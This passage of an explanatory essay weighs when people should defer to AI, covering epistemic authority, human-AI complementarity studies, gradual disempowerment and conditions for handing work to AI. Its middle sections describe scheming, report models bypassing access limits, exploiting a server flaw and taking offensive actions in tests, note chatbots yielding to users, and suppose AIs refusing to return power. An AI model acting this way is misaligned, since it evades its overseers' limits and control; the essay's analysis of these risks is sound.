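- Authorities don't know everything, and a layperson may have a good reason that the authority has missed. Users of an AI system see its excellent record but not its reasoning, so they may wrongly assume that it has allowed for everything they know.
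- People can get stuck trusting bad authorities. A human authority who is going wrong may hesitate or break the rules of the field, but Lange thinks AI gives few such signs, and it may also control what its users get to see.
- Someone who drops their own reasons and receives a bare verdict is left with no reasons at all. A doctor who defers to an unexplained diagnosis is in this position.

The objection that AI misses relevant reasons seems the strongest, because missing them would lead to mistakes. The objection that AI gives verdicts without reasons concerns understanding more than accuracy, and many current systems do give reasons, although these may not be what produced the answer. The objection that AI shows no hesitation is not always true, since some systems report a confidence level that tracks their accuracy fairly well.

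Lange proposes that users treat an AI's output as a contributory reason, to weigh with their own reasons. Under the working rule, users defer by default, and withhold or reconsider their deference if one of four conditions holds. The table lists these conditions alongside the exceptions that defenders of preemption already allow. Grundmann discusses those exceptions, and Jäger (2022) summarises them in the handbook chapter *Epistemic Authority*.

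| Lange's condition | What a defender of preemption can say |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself | Preemption covers only the authority's own field |
| There is evidence of bias or repeated errors | The system no longer counts as an authority |
| A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | Disagreement among authorities is a reason to reject a verdict |
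| The user has a reason that the system plausibly didn't consider | Preemption applies only to evidence the authority already has |

The two rules will usually lead a user to do the same thing, including when a verdict merely seems absurd. Grundmann thinks that a logic student whose instructor insists an apparently hopeless argument is valid should accept that it is. On a full total evidence view, a strong enough conviction could outweigh the instructor's word. But Lange's four conditions don't include finding the answer hard to believe, so Lange's rule is closer to Grundmann's position than Lange's definition suggests.

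Even doctors who accept all the machine's answers can use their own reasons to tell which answers are less certain. In the example of the 1,000 cases, the machine is right 95 per cent of the time when the doctor agrees and 73 per cent when the doctor doesn't. Doctors who put their own reasons aside would be 90 per cent confident in every answer and wouldn't know which patients to watch closely. Keeping those reasons would help less if the machine gave confidence scores that were already lower for the disputed cases.

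### Can users tell when to stop deferring?

Lange's conditions are useful only if people can recognise them. A doctor may not know that a system's developers tested it only on adults, and one doctor will not easily notice that a system has got worse. Someone who checks 20 answers a month from a system with a 10 per cent error rate will, by chance, find four or more mistakes about once every seven or eight months. Four is also the number they would expect in a typical month if the error rate had doubled. A hospital that pools the results from all its doctors could spot the change much sooner, so institutions seem better placed than individual users to check reliability.

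Disagreement between authorities is easy to see. But two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems.

It can be very hard to know whether an authority has considered your reasons. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and left without explaining. Bocheński eventually did as he was told, but it is unclear from the story whether the instructor had considered the trainee's reasons.

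Users of a simple risk score are better off than Bocheński, because they can read the list of inputs and see that something like a broken leg isn't on it. Lange suggests giving a chatbot the missing fact and asking for a new assessment. That often works, though chatbots sometimes give way to a user's suggestion whether or not it is good.

Lange admits that few current systems meet the standard for an authority, which includes sustained accuracy, ongoing checks and some way for users to notice problems. Narrow medical imaging systems come closest. On this view, users have no general reason to defer by default to most other systems.

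### Where useful human information comes from

A doctor who overrides the machine well must know something that its answer leaves out. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) provides a test for this. The test extends the method used in the study of patients with gut bleeding, which grouped patients whose recorded facts were identical. Identical cases are rare in complicated data such as X-rays, so the new method groups cases that a chosen set of models cannot distinguish.

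More exactly, a group S is indistinguishable if, for every model f in the set,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Here X is the data the models receive, Y is the outcome and α is a small tolerance. The covariance measures how much a model's predictions rise and fall with the outcome. If it is close to zero for every model, none of them can separate the sick from the healthy very well within the group. If an expert's predictions still vary with the outcome in that group, the expert adds information that none of the models can.

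Suppose a group contains 100 patients, of whom 50 are sick, and the models can't tell them apart. The best they can do is give everyone a 50 per cent chance of being sick, for a mean squared error of 0.25. A doctor picks out 35 of the sick patients but also wrongly picks 15 healthy ones. Giving a 70 per cent chance to those the doctor picked and 30 per cent to the rest lowers the error to 0.21. Alur and colleagues prove that the gain is at least four times the square of the covariance between the expert's predictions and the outcome, minus a small allowance for α. The covariance here is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, which gives a gain of 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 before that allowance.

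A test of the method used 500 chest X-rays and eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition to detect a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, three radiologists did about as well as the models. But all eight models marked the same 148 patients, nearly 30 per cent, as having the condition, and in this group the radiologists' answers corresponded more closely to the true diagnoses than any model's. One radiologist correctly cleared 43 per cent of the patients in this group without the condition while still catching 84 per cent of those with it.

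That is good evidence that the radiologists had extra information, but letting them overrule the models wouldn't have been worthwhile. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition. The radiologist just described would have changed the models' answer in 35 cases and been right in 18 of them, a net gain of one correct diagnosis. Another would have been right in 20 of 49 cases, a net loss of nine, and the third in 8 of 15, a net gain of one.

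The information is more useful for adjusting confidence. A patient in the group had a 72 per cent chance of having the condition before the first radiologist gave an opinion. If the radiologist said no, the chance fell to 49 per cent, which might well justify a scan. Part of the advantage may come from how the answers were marked, however, because the correct answer was defined as the majority vote of five other radiologists, who might share the first one's habits of reading X-rays.

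These radiologists saw only the X-ray, as the model did, but read it differently, and a better model might learn to read it their way. In another test, people guessed from photographs which groups had solved an escape-room puzzle. Alur and colleagues compared them with a model that used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The model was right 72 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for the best set of human judges. But the people's guesses still carried information that no model of its type could extract from those features, perhaps because they noticed something the features left out.

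### Sending each case to the better judge

An organisation can divide up the cases in advance instead of asking people to decide when to override the machine. Usually, the machine handles the cases where it is confident and people handle the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on the task of judging whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models were factually accurate. They ran an AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with it.

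| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone (majority vote) | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Sent to AI or people by AI confidence | 89.3% | 71.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the 280 sentences it was unsure of. Giving them those sentences produced about 30 more correct verdicts, which accounts for the whole gain. This depended on the AI's confidence score tracking its accuracy, and on people's accuracy falling less than the AI's on the cases that were difficult for the AI. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cut-off partly because it worked well on these same sentences, which may slightly overstate the result, but a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone. When they repeated the exercise with more practised people, the combination again did better than either the people or the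 AI alone.

The improvement came from replacing human judgement in 85 per cent of cases and keeping it in the rest. Someone who wants people to weigh every decision is unlikely to see this as supplementing human judgement.

If cases go to people only when the machine has low confidence, nobody checks the cases where it is confident and wrong. In the X-ray study, all eight models agreed about the 148 patients, so a hospital that treated agreement as confidence would not have sent those patients to the radiologists, who had something to add. It would be better to send people the cases where tests show that they help, and to have them check a random sample of the others.

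Many organisations let users decide when to follow the machine. Alur and colleagues imagine one doctor who ignores a risk score for patients with high blood pressure and another who ignores it for anyone over 65. The first doctor needs the score that works best for patients without high blood pressure, and the second might need a different one. Alur and colleagues prove that a single model can serve both doctors nearly as well as possible if they ignore it in simple enough patterns, but not if they ignore it arbitrarily.

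Any division of labour can also go out of date. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" because the people in their studies improved with practice, and the AI will change too.

### Evidence of reliability, not a score to maximise

Researchers usually treat complementarity as a strict pass-or-fail test:

team error < min(person's error, machine's error)

The doctor who reached 920 passes the test, but human-AI teams often fail it in experiments. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, think that researchers have expected too much of it. There is little theory behind it of how people and machines should combine their answers. Nobody can apply it until the right answers are known, so it can't help a doctor with today's patient. It compares the team only with its own members, so a person who is right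 52 per cent of the time and a machine that is right 55 per cent of the time would pass by reaching 58 per cent together. It also ignores how large the gain is, what it takes to achieve, and whether some group of patients does worse as a result.

If the doctor spent five minutes on each of the 1,000 cases, those 20 extra right answers would take about 83 hours of work, or just over four hours for each mistake avoided. A hospital might spend that time to catch cancers, but not to sort appointment letters.

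Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity as evidence that a person and a machine working together are reliable. They draw on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. On this view, a patient who can't check a diagnosis may still reasonably accept it if the process behind it is reliable. A record of the team doing better than either the person or the machine alone is one sign of reliability. Other evidence includes whether the team is predicting the right thing, how well it has handled new kinds of cases, and whether anyone trains the users and monitors the system after updates.

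On this account, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A person who always followed a perfect machine would be part of a very reliable process, even though no team can beat such a machine. Two poor judges can do better together than either does alone and still not be reliable enough to trust.

Ferrario and colleagues give the example of Clarice, a forensic examiner who uses a speaker-recognition tool to compare recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. Clarice and the tool usually agree, and working together makes them only slightly more accurate. Each further round of comparison takes time and needs documentation that will hold up under cross-examination, so pursuing the extra accuracy delays trials. The laboratory is better off relying on peer review and on clear limits to when examiners may use the tool. Ferrario and colleagues therefore advise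 regulators not to legally require complementarity, since organisations would then pursue small gains in accuracy and neglect the rest of the process.

The advice is sensible, but organisations could use it to excuse some poor results. There is no agreed way to weigh the different signs of reliability, so a hospital could point to its excellent training and audits to defend a human check that makes its diagnoses worse. Ferrario and colleagues do want organisations to report whether the team outperforms both the human and the AI working alone, by how much and at what cost. The hospital would then at least have to disclose that its doctors' overrides were wrong more often than right.

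## The case for keeping authority with people until AI can be trusted

If a hospital finds that doctors do more harm than good when they override an AI system, it can abolish the override, then restore it if the system gets worse. Other transfers of authority would be much harder to undo. If a government let AI systems run its police, army and courts, and those systems then pursued aims of their own, people might be unable to take that authority back.

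For advocates of waiting, the dispute is about when to give AI authority, and whether anyone could take it back if things went badly. They would start with decisions where mistakes are easy to correct.

### What a good average leaves out

An advanced AI system might behave well during a trial in order to gain power. Meehl's formulas, such as a parole table, could be wrong, but they had no aims and so couldn't do this. Researchers call this behavior scheming. A scheming system pursues goals its developers never intended, and acts as they want only while that helps it. It would have an excellent record until it could gain by misbehaving, so that record would be weak evidence of what it would do with real power.

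A very capable system can also do the wrong thing without scheming. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that during tests and everyday work inside the company, its AI, Claude, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Claude also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall someone in the area who matched the description.

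Anthropic found that these actions had minimal real-world effects and rated them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. In its study of those earlier incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation. The model, Claude Mythos 5, still took offensive actions, although it wrote that real harm was now more likely. It never hid the evidence or strayed from the exercise.

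The models pursued the tasks people had set them and don't appear to have been scheming, but they used means those people would have forbidden. A test that scored only task success could have given them full marks. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. It could do this because it still controlled the connection. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that several properties that let people oversee frontier models are weakening, so such problems may become harder to catch.

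Average error rates also don't show whether mistakes are likely to happen together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each rely on a different doctor, and each doctor has a 1 per cent chance of making a disastrous mistake this year. About ten hospitals will have a disaster, and it is almost impossible that more than 30 will. Now suppose all 1,000 use copies of one system, which has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that causes the same disaster everywhere. The average error rate is the same and the expected number of disasters is still ten, but there is now a 99 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 at once. A health service can survive ten disasters and learn from them, but it may not survive 1,000.

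### How people could lose authority without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their authority even if no AI tried to seize it. They reason that societies look after people partly because they need them. The argument has six steps.

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
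2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do it just by being needed. A state that depends on its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials can't ignore them completely.
3. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little if the employer doesn't need the strikers, and a state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters.
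4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, such as addictive entertainment. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people have.
5. The damage spreads from one system to another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more of them.
6. In the end people can't command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to secure what they need to survive.

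The economic argument is that if machines did all the work, nothing in the market itself would keep money flowing to consumers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to paying for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so most production is by people and for people. You can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and you have the money because somebody wants your work.

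Competition, which also worries Collins, pushes companies to weaken human oversight. A company that insists on strict human oversight will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't, and may go out of business. Firms and students will also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more necessary when they arrive.

People might not feel the loss for a while, because they could grow richer while their share of influence shrank. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better means than ever to make and share their art but little influence over the states around them. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, making necessities unaffordable even as the economy grew rapidly.

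The paper calls the loss "effectively irreversible", because people would have lost the votes, strikes and spending power they would use to reverse it. The argument therefore bears on when to hand over authority. Evidence that each handover is an improvement leaves out the combined effect of all the handovers on everybody's bargaining power.

### Would everybody lose it?

Tom Davidson, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, raised a serious objection in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025). If AIs don't earn wages, the income from their work goes to the people who own them, and if they do, governments can tax those wages and give people the money. Films, songs and ideologies would also still have to appeal to people with money. So unless the AIs are misaligned, the process should end with power concentrated among a few people, which is bad but different from all of humanity losing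 control.

Davidson doubts that the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose power if alignment works. There are only dozens of them, and they could have truthful superintelligent advisers to warn them that they are heading for disaster. It would be odd for them to keep competing until they had lost everything. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite technical alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If the problem develops slowly, people will also have time to study it and respond as it emerges, with AI to help them.

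This is a strong reply to the claim that all humans would lose, but it offers much less to everyone outside the small group. A nurse whose vote doesn't count and whose work nobody needs has lost authority, whether to machines or to shareholders, and Davidson accepts that danger.

Defenders of the original argument question what "aligned" means here. An AI that does what its developer wants would count as aligned in the ordinary sense, but the developer may want to win customers. They also doubt that ownership is enough to preserve influence. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth.

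Davidson's own attempt to improve the argument may be its most plausible version. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete for users, who come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. Truthful advisers are still available, but users don't want to hear their warnings and adopt beliefs that excuse what they are already doing.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) raises a sociological objection to the story of gradual disempowerment, in which every feedback makes matters worse. People react to what they think is coming. Customers who believe a sound bank is about to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, and workers and voters who expect AI to make them powerless could organise against it long before it does. On this view, the future is likely to contain conflicts, reversals and different paths in different countries.

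Jedlička's objection makes a smooth slide into powerlessness seem less likely, but there is still reason for caution. Resistance works best while the economy and the state still need the people who are resisting. The same is true of responding to problems as they emerge, as Davidson suggests, so both objections rely on people noticing the trouble while they still have some leverage.

### When to let AI take over safety work

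If people should keep authority until AI can be trusted with it, someone has to specify what would justify that trust. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, does this for AI safety work. By "deferring", Greenblatt means letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside dangers and choosing a strategy. That is close to a complete handoff of decisions within this field. Deferring would require roughly the following:

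- The AIs aren't scheming against the people who rely on them.
- They have good judgement on problems where nobody can check the answer. They should be about as good as top human experts at safety research, strategy and the more philosophical questions, and should really apply themselves.
- They are corrigible, which means that they accept correction and shutdown through an official channel under human control and don't try to obstruct it.
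- They stay this way while thousands of copies, or hundreds of thousands, work for months at perhaps 50 times human speed.

Under Greenblatt's plan, people would keep the long-run choices about values, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with the rest of space. The handoff essay by Bentham's Bulldog takes almost the opposite position, setting out conditions that lead up to giving AI those choices. The two also disagree about how intelligent AI should be before people defer to it. Bentham's Bulldog would mostly wait until it is far more intelligent than people, whereas Greenblatt would defer to AIs only slightly above the minimum needed for the job, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. These AIs would still be fast enough, and could decide later whether to build more intelligent ones.

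The first AIs wouldn't have to be perfect. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which each generation is good enough to make the next one better aligned and wiser. To illustrate, if the first generation had a flaw of size 10 and each generation passed on 80 per cent of its flaw, a flaw of about 1.1 would remain after the tenth handover. At 110 per cent, it would grow to about 26. A small difference at the start could therefore decide whether later generations reduce the flaw or make it worse. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works or how hard it is to reach.

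It would be hard to tell whether an AI had met the conditions. Developers can test it on smaller projects, but they can't rehearse the real one, in which AIs might build more powerful AIs or lobby governments. The tests are also weak evidence if the AI is scheming, and Greenblatt mostly assumes that other research has ruled that out. Since Greenblatt thinks scheming accounts for a large part of the difficulty, the rest of the plan depends heavily on that assumption.

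Some people object that safety researchers disagree so much that nobody could say what good judgement looks like. Greenblatt replies that many thoughtful researchers have good enough judgement, including some who disagree with each other enormously. Poor choices might make the work several times slower without making it fail. And if people did the work themselves, they would have the same disagreements.

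Developers don't have to hand over everything at once. If an AI were reliable at research but poor at strategy, people could keep choosing the strategy until a later system was good enough. Greenblatt would much prefer to have years for the handover, and thinks that deferring in a rush poses huge risks. But if there is no way to get more time, a rushed handover might still be the best option. Deferring would then only have to be better than the alternatives, so even a rather untrustworthy AI could qualify if the alternatives were bad enough.

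### Trust too early, decisions too late

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects the people in charge of AI programmes to trust AI too early, while the risk of misalignment is still high, and to hand off decisions to it too late, when human approval mostly slows things down.

In the worst period, an AI company's systems would run their own data centres and have permission to improve themselves, so they could take over if they tried. Officials would still insist on approving each decision, such as how to stop an epidemic, even though the systems would handle it better. Society would bear most of the danger of relying on AI and get only part of the benefit. Kokotajlo isn't confident that insisting on human approval would be a mistake, because an AI can be honest and obedient but still have the wrong priorities.

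Greenblatt worries about a similar bias. Handing decisions to AI sounds scarier than building a more powerful model, so developers may go ahead with the model while putting off preparations for the handover. If that is right, a law requiring a human signature on every important decision could reassure the public without doing much for safety. A government that wanted to keep real authority would pay at least as much attention to who can shut the systems down, who controls the computers they run on and whether they may design their successors.

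People might have reasons to give AIs authority early. For example, two rival states might want AIs to enforce a treaty because neither believes the other's promises. This would work only if both states could verify what the AIs would do, and researchers can't yet determine a modern model's intentions by inspecting its inner workings, as they might by reading an ordinary program.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

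A small American experiment shows one way to pass authority to AI in stages. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles with a phone, and in 10 to 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The stages below come from the company's account, as reported in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

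| Stage | Patients | What doctors do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation | Not stated |

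To move up a stage, the company must get written approval from the state and meet safety targets, including 95 per cent agreement with the doctors and no serious adverse events. By the final stage, the AI has gone from recommending to deciding alone, with spot checks. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes the programme as a one-year pilot limited to treatments applied to the skin.

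The thresholds are less demanding than they may sound. If 3 per cent of patients would have a serious reaction to a drug, there is still about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none among the first 100. Seeing none among 500 rules out, with the same confidence, only rates above about 0.6 per cent. That may be good enough for an acne cream, but not for a drug that can kill.

Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect measure. The doctors in the first stage review an answer the AI has already given, which may influence them. An AI that was better than the doctors could also miss the target by being right when they were wrong. The monthly sample can miss errors too. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten were faulty, a random 10 per cent sample would miss all ten about a third of the time, although the rule about side effects would catch some of them.

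Still, the design has much of what advocates of waiting ask for. It starts with a condition where mistakes are usually mild, each stage produces evidence for the next, and a public body has to agree before the company goes further. If the AI does badly, Utah still has plenty of dermatologists to treat patients. The method would be hard to extend to bigger decisions. An AI can't negotiate 100 peace treaties under supervision before being trusted to negotiate one alone, and an AI that was scheming would pass the early stages easily.

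### Handing authority back

Some forecasters think that even a very large handoff of authority to AIs might be temporary. In an emergency, such as an arms race that people couldn't stop, AIs could take charge, use their negotiating skill to slow the race, and then return authority. Until then, they would pursue modest goals, consult people often, and put off permanent decisions.

Even wise AIs might not give authority back. An AI that cared only about good results might refuse to return power to people who would use it worse. This is a reason to require corrigibility as well as good judgement, as Greenblatt does. Greenblatt would also have the AIs gather influence and resources for people to take over later.

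Taking authority back from an AI also requires people who can still do the work. Suppose a finance ministry lets an AI write the national budget for ten years. Parliament keeps the legal right to reject it, but the ministry has moved its economists to other jobs, the forecasts come from the same AI, and nobody else has a budget ready. Parliament could vote to take the budget back and be unable to write one. The remaining staff might also have lost the skill through lack of practice.

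A country that wanted to keep the option open would have to pay for it. It could keep a smaller team of economists with their own data and have them write the whole budget every few years. The better the AI performed, the more this would look like a waste of money, and the ministry would face the same pressure to cut costs that Kulveit and colleagues describe in companies. A legal duty to keep the team would help, at least while voters still had enough influence to defend it.

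### What waiting costs

A simple calculation shows when delay is worthwhile. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that waiting a year before handing over some set of decisions costs 20 units, in whatever people value, and that the extra research and testing cuts the chance of a permanent loss of control from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. If that loss would cost L units, waiting saves 0.03 × L on average. So it pays when

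0.03 × L > 20, or L > about 667

The permanent loss has to be more than about 33 times as bad as the year's delay. Losing control of a country for good would surely be that bad, but installing a poor letter-sorting system would not, because the post office could replace it. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Illustration | Cost of the delay | Reduction in the chance of permanent loss | Waiting pays if the loss exceeds |
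|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 3 percentage points | 667 |
| The delay is more expensive | 100 | 3 points | 3,333 |
| The delay brings a 1-point risk of its own | 20 | 2 points | 1,000 |
| Researchers learn little in the year | 20 | 0.5 points | 4,000 |

The case for waiting also weakens as people learn more. Suppose the permanent loss would be 2,000 units, and each year of delay loses 20. The first year reduces the expected permanent loss by 60 units, so it is worth waiting. If a second year would cut the risk only from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, it would save just 10 units, and people should hand over authority. Someone who always wants another year, whatever the last one showed, is arguing against ever handing over.

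Delay can do a lot of harm, often to people who have no part in the decision. The benefits official, for example, made 100 more mistakes in every 1,000 claims than an AI would have. At that rate, an office that handles 50,000 claims a year would make 5,000 more wrong decisions for each year it waited. Wrong decisions about benefits can be corrected on appeal, and the office can switch the AI off, so using it risks little permanent loss. A short trial would be reasonable, but a delay of several years would be hard to defend.

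Human control over bigger decisions has its own dangers. People already have nuclear weapons and may soon find it easier to make new diseases, and it isn't obvious that they will go another century without using either. Davidson compares leaving big decisions to humans, once well-aligned AI exists, to leaving them to a ten-year-old, and thinks that refusing to hand over could be "a grave mistake". The comparison applies only once people have established that the AI is well aligned, which the delay is meant to give them time to do. After that, waiting longer would only prolong the dangers.

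A pause gives everybody time to study the risks if all the leading developers observe it, but a company that pauses alone may only lose its lead. If a careful developer's system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a permanent loss, and waiting a year lets a careless rival take the lead with a system that has a 10 per cent chance, the delay doubles the risk of that loss.

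## Is conscious reasoning a reliable way to find the truth?

Waiting before handing authority to AI gives people time to think, which helps only if thinking brings them closer to the truth. Philosophers since Socrates have mostly assumed that it does. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith used evidence from psychology to challenge this assumption in *On Reflection* (2012).

Reflection means checking one's own beliefs and reasons by reasoning about them. In one of Kornblith's examples, a juror in a murder trial stops to ask whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict. Kornblith doubts that this juror is much more likely to be right than one who just reacts to the evidence, though most defendants would prefer the juror who reflects.

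### Kornblith's argument

A juror has to check their verdict with the same memory, attention and prejudices that produced it. If dislike of the defendant made weak evidence look strong the first time, it will probably do so again.

Reflection also tends to defend what a person already thinks. *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (Ambardekar, 2024) summarises research showing that people remember evidence for their beliefs better than evidence against them, accept new support more readily than new objections, and search where they are likely to find support. Reflecting may therefore make someone more confident without making them more accurate.

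Checking beliefs improves their overall accuracy only if it removes a larger share of the false ones than of the true ones. Suppose a person holds 100 beliefs, of which 80 are true. If checking leads them to drop 12 of the 20 false beliefs and 4 of the true ones, they keep 76 true beliefs and 8 false ones, so about 90 per cent are true. If they instead drop 1 false belief and 4 true ones, they keep 76 true beliefs and 19 false ones. The proportion of true beliefs is still 80 per cent, but they would now feel that every remaining belief had passed a test.

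Kornblith also argues against philosophers who think a belief is justified only if the person who holds it has reflected on it. Reflection produces another belief, such as "my evidence is good". By the same rule, the person must reflect on that belief too, and so on without end. Nobody can finish an infinite series of reflections, so nobody would have any justified beliefs.

The regress argument succeeds against the claim that reflection is required, but not against the ordinary view that it often helps. A factory can benefit from inspecting its products even if nobody inspects the inspectors. The psychological arguments are a more serious threat to that view, and their strength depends on how often reflection goes wrong. A review of Kornblith's later book, *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise*, quotes a fairly moderate answer, that reflection is "a mixed bag", sometimes improving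 beliefs, sometimes making them worse and sometimes doing neither.

### Mistaken reports of one's own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 people in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical. From left to right, they got 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the votes. People said they had chosen for the knit, weave or workmanship. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

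Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their judgements. Instead, they work out a plausible cause, much as a stranger would. An older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier fits this account. Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier hinted at this by brushing against a cord so that it swayed. Many then solved the problem, but said the answer had just dawned on them or credited a course they had once taken.

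People can even explain choices they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some of the 15 rounds, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. In three rounds, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, or about a quarter counting people who later said they had suspected something. When they noticed nothing, they usually gave reasons for preferring the face in front of them. One participant mentioned liking earrings, though the woman they had chosen wore none.

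This effect, which the researchers called choice blindness, also occurs with moral opinions. In a study published in 2012, Hall, Johansson and a colleague asked 160 people how far they agreed with a list of moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of them. When the participants went back over their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it.

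These experiments are good evidence that people's explanations can be sincere and wrong, but weaker evidence that people choose badly. The pairs of stockings were identical, so no choice could have been a mistake. Ben Newell and David Shanks, who reviewed this research in 2014, also suggest that shoppers may have compared the pairs from left to right, switching to the latest one whenever it seemed at least as good. The shoppers' remarks about the weave might then have been honest reports of those comparisons, and position would have mattered only because it set the order of comparison.

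Ambardekar argues that people don't need to know why they hold a belief in order to correct it. For example, a detective might suspect the butler out of prejudice. If asked for reasons, the detective will give respectable ones and feel reassured. But if the detective rereads the evidence and asks only who committed the murder, they may notice that the butler's employer planted a clue, and so correct the mistake without ever discovering the prejudice.

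That seems right, and in practice it suggests looking again at the evidence rather than at oneself. But the same prejudice could distort the second reading. Ambardekar presents the detective as proof that such a correction is possible, but doesn't estimate how often it happens.

### Reasoning in company

Ambardekar's main reply is that Kornblith's evidence concerns people who reflect alone. A juror can also reflect with eleven others, who have different prejudices and no need to defend that juror's initial view.

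The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue, in a 2011 paper and in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others and judge whether to be persuaded. A person who wants to persuade has little use for objections to their own case, so they search for support and stop at the first argument that seems adequate. But listeners who believe whatever they hear will be cheated, so we should expect people to be demanding about arguments from others. On this theory, people should reason better together than alone, because their bias towards their own side does little harm when somebody else is there to attack their arguments.

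In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues used a method from choice blindness research to test how critically people judge their own arguments. People solved reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments. Later, the researchers showed them one of their own arguments as if it came from another participant. Among those who didn't notice it was their own, 56 per cent in one experiment and 58 per cent in another rejected it. They were more likely to reject it if it was wrong, so they were not just being contrary. They could recognise a bad argument but had held their own to a lower standard.

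The best-known group result uses a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to say which cards you must turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people choose E, or E and 4, but the correct answer is E and 7. A vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

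David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to 143 students in 1998. Only 9 per cent of those working alone solved it, but 15 of 20 groups of five or six (75 per cent) did. This suggests that discussion produced right answers that no member had brought to it. If 9 per cent of individuals can solve the puzzle, the chance that a group of five contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38 per cent, and for a group of six it is about 43 per cent. With only 20 groups, the 75 per cent figure could easily be off by 15 or 20 points, but even 55 per cent would be more than those chances predict.

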